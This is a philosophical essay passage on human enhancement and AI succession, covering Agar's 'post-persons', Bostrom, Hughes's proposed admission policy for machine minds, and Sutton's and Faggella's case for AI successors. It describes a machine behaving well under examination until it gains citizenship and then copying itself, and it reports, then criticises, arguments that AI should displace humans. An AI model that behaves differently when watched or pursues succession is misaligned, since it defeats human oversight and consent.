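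A more basic doubt is whether a human could ever have a reason to become something else. Blake, in *Technological Transcendence*, discusses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that a person can't choose a nonhuman life, because their present life gives them no context for judging it. Blake replies that humans naturally try to exceed their limits, so wanting to become more than human can be a very human wish. Bostrom is less sure that this is human nature, and notes that people have often persecuted inventors. But his argument and Blackford's don't require a universal urge to improve, only that many people dislike growing frail and forgetful, and that staying human isn't the only thing they value.

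Agar also relies on precaution. He asks enthusiasts to show that they can avoid the dark outcomes he describes, instead of requiring critics to prove that those outcomes will happen. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that a precautionary rule is only a template until someone specifies how bad the outcome must be, how strong the evidence must be, and what people should do about it. The rule can also support enhancement, since someone who agreed with Musk could say that staying unenhanced alongside superintelligent machines might be catastrophic and ask Agar to prove otherwise. With a possible catastrophe on each side, we have to compare how likely they are.

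### Why enhanced people might have separate interests

Humans restrain each other partly because each can help or harm the others. Agar doubts this would work between humans and posthumans any more than it does between chimpanzees and humans. Posthumans would have little to gain from bargaining with humans, and they might not share the tastes and relationships that make people care about each other. Even kind posthumans might restrict people's freedom for reasons people couldn't understand.

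He also thinks that people who expected to live for a very long time would have good reason to test medicines on people who didn't. The numbers show why. Hughes and Bostrom (2007), in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, answered one of his earlier articles with a letter each, and Bostrom's says that without lethal diseases life expectancy would be about 1,000 years. If a drug trial carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, someone with 40 years left loses an average of

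40 × 365 / 10,000 ≈ 1.5 days,

and someone with 1,000 years left loses 36.5 days. The long-lived person therefore has 25 times as much to lose.

This gives long-lived people a motive to let others take the risks, but people don't always act on such motives. A 20-year-old has several times as many years left as an 80-year-old, yet the young don't force the old into drug trials, because they have grandparents and expect to be old themselves. Long-lived posthumans might have neither reason for restraint once the last of their unenhanced relatives had died.

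### Could a posthuman count for more than a person?

Agar's later argument suggests that posthumans might be morally entitled to sacrifice people. This is more disturbing than Kevin Warwick's account of cyborgs who ignore humans the way people ignore a mooing cow, because Warwick never claims that the cyborgs would be right to do so. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar (2012) begins with moral status, which is how much a being counts in its own right compared with others. Most people would rescue a cat from a fire before a rock, and a person before a cat. Agar asks whether there could be "post-persons" whom everyone ought to rescue before a person.

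The philosopher Allen Buchanan expects enhancement to produce cleverer persons with the same moral status as everyone else. In his view, a person is a being that can act for reasons, hold others accountable and be held accountable itself. This ability is a threshold, and everyone who meets it has the same status. A brilliant judge's life therefore doesn't count for more than a defendant's, even though the judge reasons better than most defendants.

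Agar replies that passing one threshold doesn't rule out a higher one. A language school may put everyone with moderate Spanish in the intermediate class, despite small differences between them, and still have an advanced class. Similarly, all humans who can reason might have the same moral status without that status being the highest.

Buchanan also argues that persons are already inviolable, which seems to rule out any higher moral status. Agar replies with the philosopher Jeff McMahan's view that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people would accept the deaths of a few workers at a nuclear plant if that were the only way to save a town. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person to save 10,000 others, but permissible to kill one post-person only to save a million people. The post-person would then be less violable than the person.

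The most serious difficulty is that nobody can say what ability would put a being in the higher class. Agar thinks we should expect this, because anyone who fully understood the post-persons' kind of reasoning would be able to do it, and so would already be a post-person. He therefore proposes to trust sincere beings of superior intellect, just as he trusts mathematicians that 0.999… equals 1, even though the claim still seems absurd to him. He adds that rocks, animals and persons already occupy three levels, so there is probably a fourth somewhere in the vast range of possible minds above the human one.

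Agar's mathematical comparison weakens his argument. If *x* = 0.999…, then 10*x* = 9.999…, and subtracting *x* gives 9*x* = 9, so *x* = 1. A doubtful student can check each step, and the mathematician gains nothing by being believed. But ordinary people couldn't check a post-person's claim to higher status, and the post-person would benefit from it at their expense. Agar specifies that the post-persons are sincere, but slaveholders often sincerely believed in their own superiority.

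Three examples are also little evidence for a fourth level. Still, some philosophers think that even Buchanan's approach implies one. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that anyone who bases moral status on respect for reasoning beings is committed to giving radically enhanced people a higher status. *Weak transhumanism* (2023), by contrast, cites an argument by J. Gray that radical enhancement could lower a person's moral status.

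### Sacrifice without wrongdoing

The nuclear plant is an example of what Agar and McMahan call a "supreme emergency". Agar is more worried about "supreme opportunities", in which killing someone would bring a great benefit, because these are much more common. People perform painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for Parkinson's disease, and would be outraged if a doctor then put a monkey ahead of a human on the waiting list for treatment. Agar expects humans to be ideal subjects for research on posthuman diseases, because humans and posthumans would be so closely related.

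Agar considers two explanations for why people don't allow lethal experiments on unwilling humans, however great the benefit. The first is that the ability to reason protects humans, in which case they would keep their protection when post-persons arrived. The second is that humans are safe only because nobody ranks above them. He prefers the second because people feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys, which suggests that higher beings are generally allowed to use lower ones.

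But carrots and monkeys cannot ask for or offer a justification, so these examples fit the first explanation just as well. They give no evidence about what anyone may do to a being that can reason. Anyone who thinks the monkey experiments are wrong will also reject Agar's generalisation.

Agar assumes that the post-persons would sacrifice people only when morality allowed it. Their victims would therefore have no complaint against them, only against whoever had created beings whose needs could justify such sacrifices. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, Agar concludes that people should avoid enhancements that risk creating them.

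Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts much of this but disputes the conclusion, arguing that benefits could make up for the harms or outweigh them. Post-persons might, for example, cure so many human diseases that ordinary people were better off on the whole. Agar is pessimistic about compensation because humans have rarely shared the benefits of their research with monkeys. Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, grants that post-persons are possible but objects that Agar's argument favours ordinary persons. If post-persons counted for more, an impartial judge would have to give great weight to the good lives they would miss by never existing.

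Agar can answer that a couple who decide not to have a child wrong nobody, even though they would owe the child a great deal if they had one. This is a good answer to the charge that he mistreats post-persons, because none exist. Sparrow, in *The perils of post persons*, applauds Agar's caution and is amazed that Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom are so cheerful about their own obsolescence.

Enhanced people who believed they had a higher status might treat others in the way Agar describes, even if that belief were false.

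### Bostrom's reasons for growing up

Bostrom (2008) argues in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that for most people, some way of becoming posthuman could be good. He counts a being as posthuman if its health, intellect or emotional capacities greatly exceed what any human can reach without new technology. He imagines a reader celebrating a 170th birthday, stronger than ever, and enjoying music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad background music.

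His best argument compares this with growing up. Adults have abilities that small children can't imagine and have lost interest in most of what they once loved, but nobody thinks children would be better off staying as they are. If humans normally matured into posthumans, people would pity anyone who failed to.

Bostrom's 2007 letter also answers species-relativism. Agar had said that humans needn't adopt a dog's values just because dogs have a better sense of smell, so they needn't adopt a posthuman's values either. Bostrom agrees, but says his case starts from values people already hold. People want to avoid cancer at 70, and he sees no reason why they should stop wanting that at 170. This reply succeeds against the claim that posthuman lives have nothing to offer humans, though it is stronger for health than for pleasures that no human can yet imagine.

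But Bostrom deliberately leaves out the social consequences of enhancement, and he assumes that humans and posthumans would have the same moral status. His argument therefore can't show that people who stayed biological would be safe. His story even gives Agar some support. Early on, the reader stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends and finds new ones with better conversation. By age 170, the reader speaks a language for thoughts that unenhanced people can't have.

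The comparison with children has the same problem. Adults have authority over children, which is tolerable partly because it ends when the children grow up. Anyone who declined to become posthuman would remain under this kind of authority for life.

### Hughes and enhancement by degrees

Hughes has long argued that humans and posthumans could live as equal citizens. He predicts that the real division will be over access, between people who want everyone to have enhancements and those who side with the companies and governments that would withhold them. According to Bronstein, Agar objects that it is unclear how everyone would come to recognise their common personhood when people still deny chimpanzees political protection.

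In October 2026 Hughes partly changed his mind, arguing in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) that Agar described a real danger but attributed it to the wrong beings. He still thinks the argument is weak against enhanced humans, because enhancement comes by degrees. Spectacles, vaccines and cochlear implants all changed what bodies can do, and none created a species with separate interests. He imagines a woman who gets a brain prosthesis for dementia and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing. She is still somebody's daughter, and still votes, pays taxes, falls ill and grieves.

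He argues that superintelligent machines have no such ties. Companies are building them quickly and for profit, without fully understanding them. Agar's fear of incomprehensible beings with interests of their own therefore applies much better to these machines than to "my neighbor" with a pacemaker.

Hughes proposes a conservative "immigration policy" for machine minds. The democratic state would decide whether and how machines with wills of their own come into existence. If some do, it would examine their values and behaviour and extend their legal rights as they earned trust. They could eventually become citizens, but no company could assume citizenship for its products. Hughes admits the irony, since he favours very open immigration for people. His reason is that people already know what human migrants are, whereas even the builders of machine minds admit they don't know what they are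 making.

The policy has a difficulty that human immigration doesn't, because machines could copy themselves. A machine could behave well until it became a citizen, and 28 doublings would then turn one voter into about 268 million. The state would have to control copying as well as admission. It would also need a way to tell whether a machine had good values or was only behaving well while being examined.

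### Does his distinction hold?

Small enhancements can add up. If each new treatment raises an ability by 10%, which Agar would call moderate, 25 treatments in a row multiply it by almost eleven. Gradual change protects people only if most of them can keep up with it.

Suppose 1% of the population gets an enhancement that doubles its abilities every year, and everyone else has to wait ten years for the price to fall. By then the first group is about 1,000 times as capable. If later buyers start with the original version and double at the same rate, that ratio never shrinks. If they can buy the newest version, they catch up immediately, although the early users may already have written the rules. Hughes's case therefore depends on the wide access he prefers, and that access would have to come early.

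His own essay contains an awkward example. He calls billionaires the "hostile posthumans" of today, because wealth gives them superhuman powers and they already see their interests as separate. But billionaires also have daughters, vote, fall ill and grieve. If he is right about them, a large enough difference in power can produce the danger Agar described even among people with ordinary brains, and family ties and a human body don't prevent it.

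Hughes says a moral community should expand to include beings who can live with its members in "rough equality" and under moral codes that both sides understand. This is a better test than whether someone began life as a human. A person with a pacemaker passes easily. Someone a million times as intelligent as their neighbours fails for the same reason a superintelligent machine would, so Hughes's test leads to the same conclusion as Agar's argument when the enhancement is truly radical.

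Implants run by the same AI would be an even harder case. The people who had them would arrive one at a time, through hospitals, and would stay with their families, as Hughes wants. But one update from the supplier could still sway all of them at once. In terms of his metaphor, the AI would have entered the country through its hosts without being examined itself.

Hughes saw part of this problem in 2007, when he asked in his letter at what point modifying one's own brain amounts to selling oneself into slavery, and whether posthumans should be free to remove all their fellow-feeling for humans. He thought transhumanists would have to limit what they permitted in order to preserve the capacity for solidarity. His distinction can survive if he adds such limits. An implant's owner would have to be able to inspect it, overrule it and switch it off, and no supplier could be allowed to control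 a large part of the electorate. Without these limits, knowing that an enhanced human's mind had started out human would tell us little about whose side it was on.

### The case for succession

Some people think Agar and Hughes are too attached to humans. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, shared the 2024 Turing Award for developing reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards. In a 2023 talk he argued that AI will succeed humans and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. He asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient.

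Sutton gave his reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no authority speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can enforce one plan. He expects researchers to eventually work out how intelligence works and not to stop at the human level, and he expects the most intelligent beings to gain resources and power over time. He regards this as a major stage in the history of the universe, in which designed beings follow ones that merely reproduced. He said people can think of the machines as their offspring and be proud of them. He thinks people should try to give them good values, as they do with children, without planning their whole lives. He also agreed that change should be voluntary.

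Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, sets stricter conditions. He wants humanity to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and forms of value. He fears a careless race to build AI will produce something that meets neither condition, and he supports international coordination to prevent this.

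The view has some strengths. Most people would think it arbitrary if the first apes to use tools had prevented humans from evolving. If a machine could feel more joy and understand more than a person, its being made of silicon would be a poor reason to say its life mattered less. Many transhumanists hold a milder version. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who loves humanity "because of our capacity to flourish" and expects flourishing to involve becoming something beyond today's humans.

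Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, sees an antihumanist ideology behind the AI industry's push to build digital gods. The essay opens with an interviewer asking the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes, then explained that he wanted people to transform their hearts, minds and bodies. That puts him closer to Bostrom than to Sutton, because the people Thiel has in mind would still exist to benefit from the transformation.

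### Consciousness, aims and consent

A successor that wasn't conscious could build a civilisation across the galaxy without anybody in it enjoying anything. Bostrom compared such a world to a Disneyland without children. Nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness, so nobody can currently tell whether a successor meets Faggella's first condition.

A supporter might say that the gamble is worth taking anyway. If a human future is worth 1, a future with a conscious successor is worth *V*, one with an unconscious successor is worth nothing, and *p* is the chance of consciousness, succession is better on average when

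*pV* > 1.

With *V* at 1,000, a chance of just over 0.1% would be enough. But this calculation assumes the choice is now or never. If a century of research could raise *p* from 10% to 90%, waiting would make the gamble nine times as good, provided humans survived that long. The universe would still be there afterwards, so anybody who wants a worthy successor has a strong reason to oppose building one soon, which is roughly Faggella's position.

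A conscious machine could still have worthless or cruel aims. This is a particular problem for Sutton, because his prediction relies on intelligent beings gaining power when nobody is in charge. That kind of competition favors whatever is best at gaining power, and though it may also favor cooperation, nothing guarantees that the winner will care about joy, beauty or anyone else. Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't make the result good, just as people still try to postpone death though it has been inevitable for everyone so far. Inevitability would give people all the more reason to influence what succeeds them.

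Hughes doubts that there are moral facts independent of minds, and says that from the universe's perspective it doesn't matter who wins. He takes this as a reason to centre morality on the minds that create it, and humans are the only such minds he knows of. He argues that expanding the moral circle doesn't require letting newcomers "murder or subjugate the folks already admitted". Someone who believes in objective moral facts can reach the same practical conclusion, since even a being of great value isn't usually entitled to kill others.

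Most people haven't agreed to any of this, either. About two thirds of Americans in the AIMS surveys wanted to ban sentient AI. Sutton's comparison with children partly answers this objection, because nobody asks the old for permission before the young take over. But children usually look after their parents instead of removing them, and most parents chose to have them. Blackford, discussing another writer's plan for humans to create cosmic beings, concludes that neither reason nor morality obliges people to adopt such a project. Finding it inspiring doesn't give anyone the right to carry it out at everyone else's risk.

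The objection that humans haven't consented is much weaker against a slow, voluntary succession. Suppose every human could live out a full life, have children and keep a say in public decisions, and over many generations most families freely chose to become something else. The last biological humans might be lonely, but nobody would have pushed them aside. Sutton wants change to be voluntary, as it is in this scenario. But he also predicts that power will go to the most intelligent, with no authority able to enforce a plan, so it is hard to see who would protect the families that refused.
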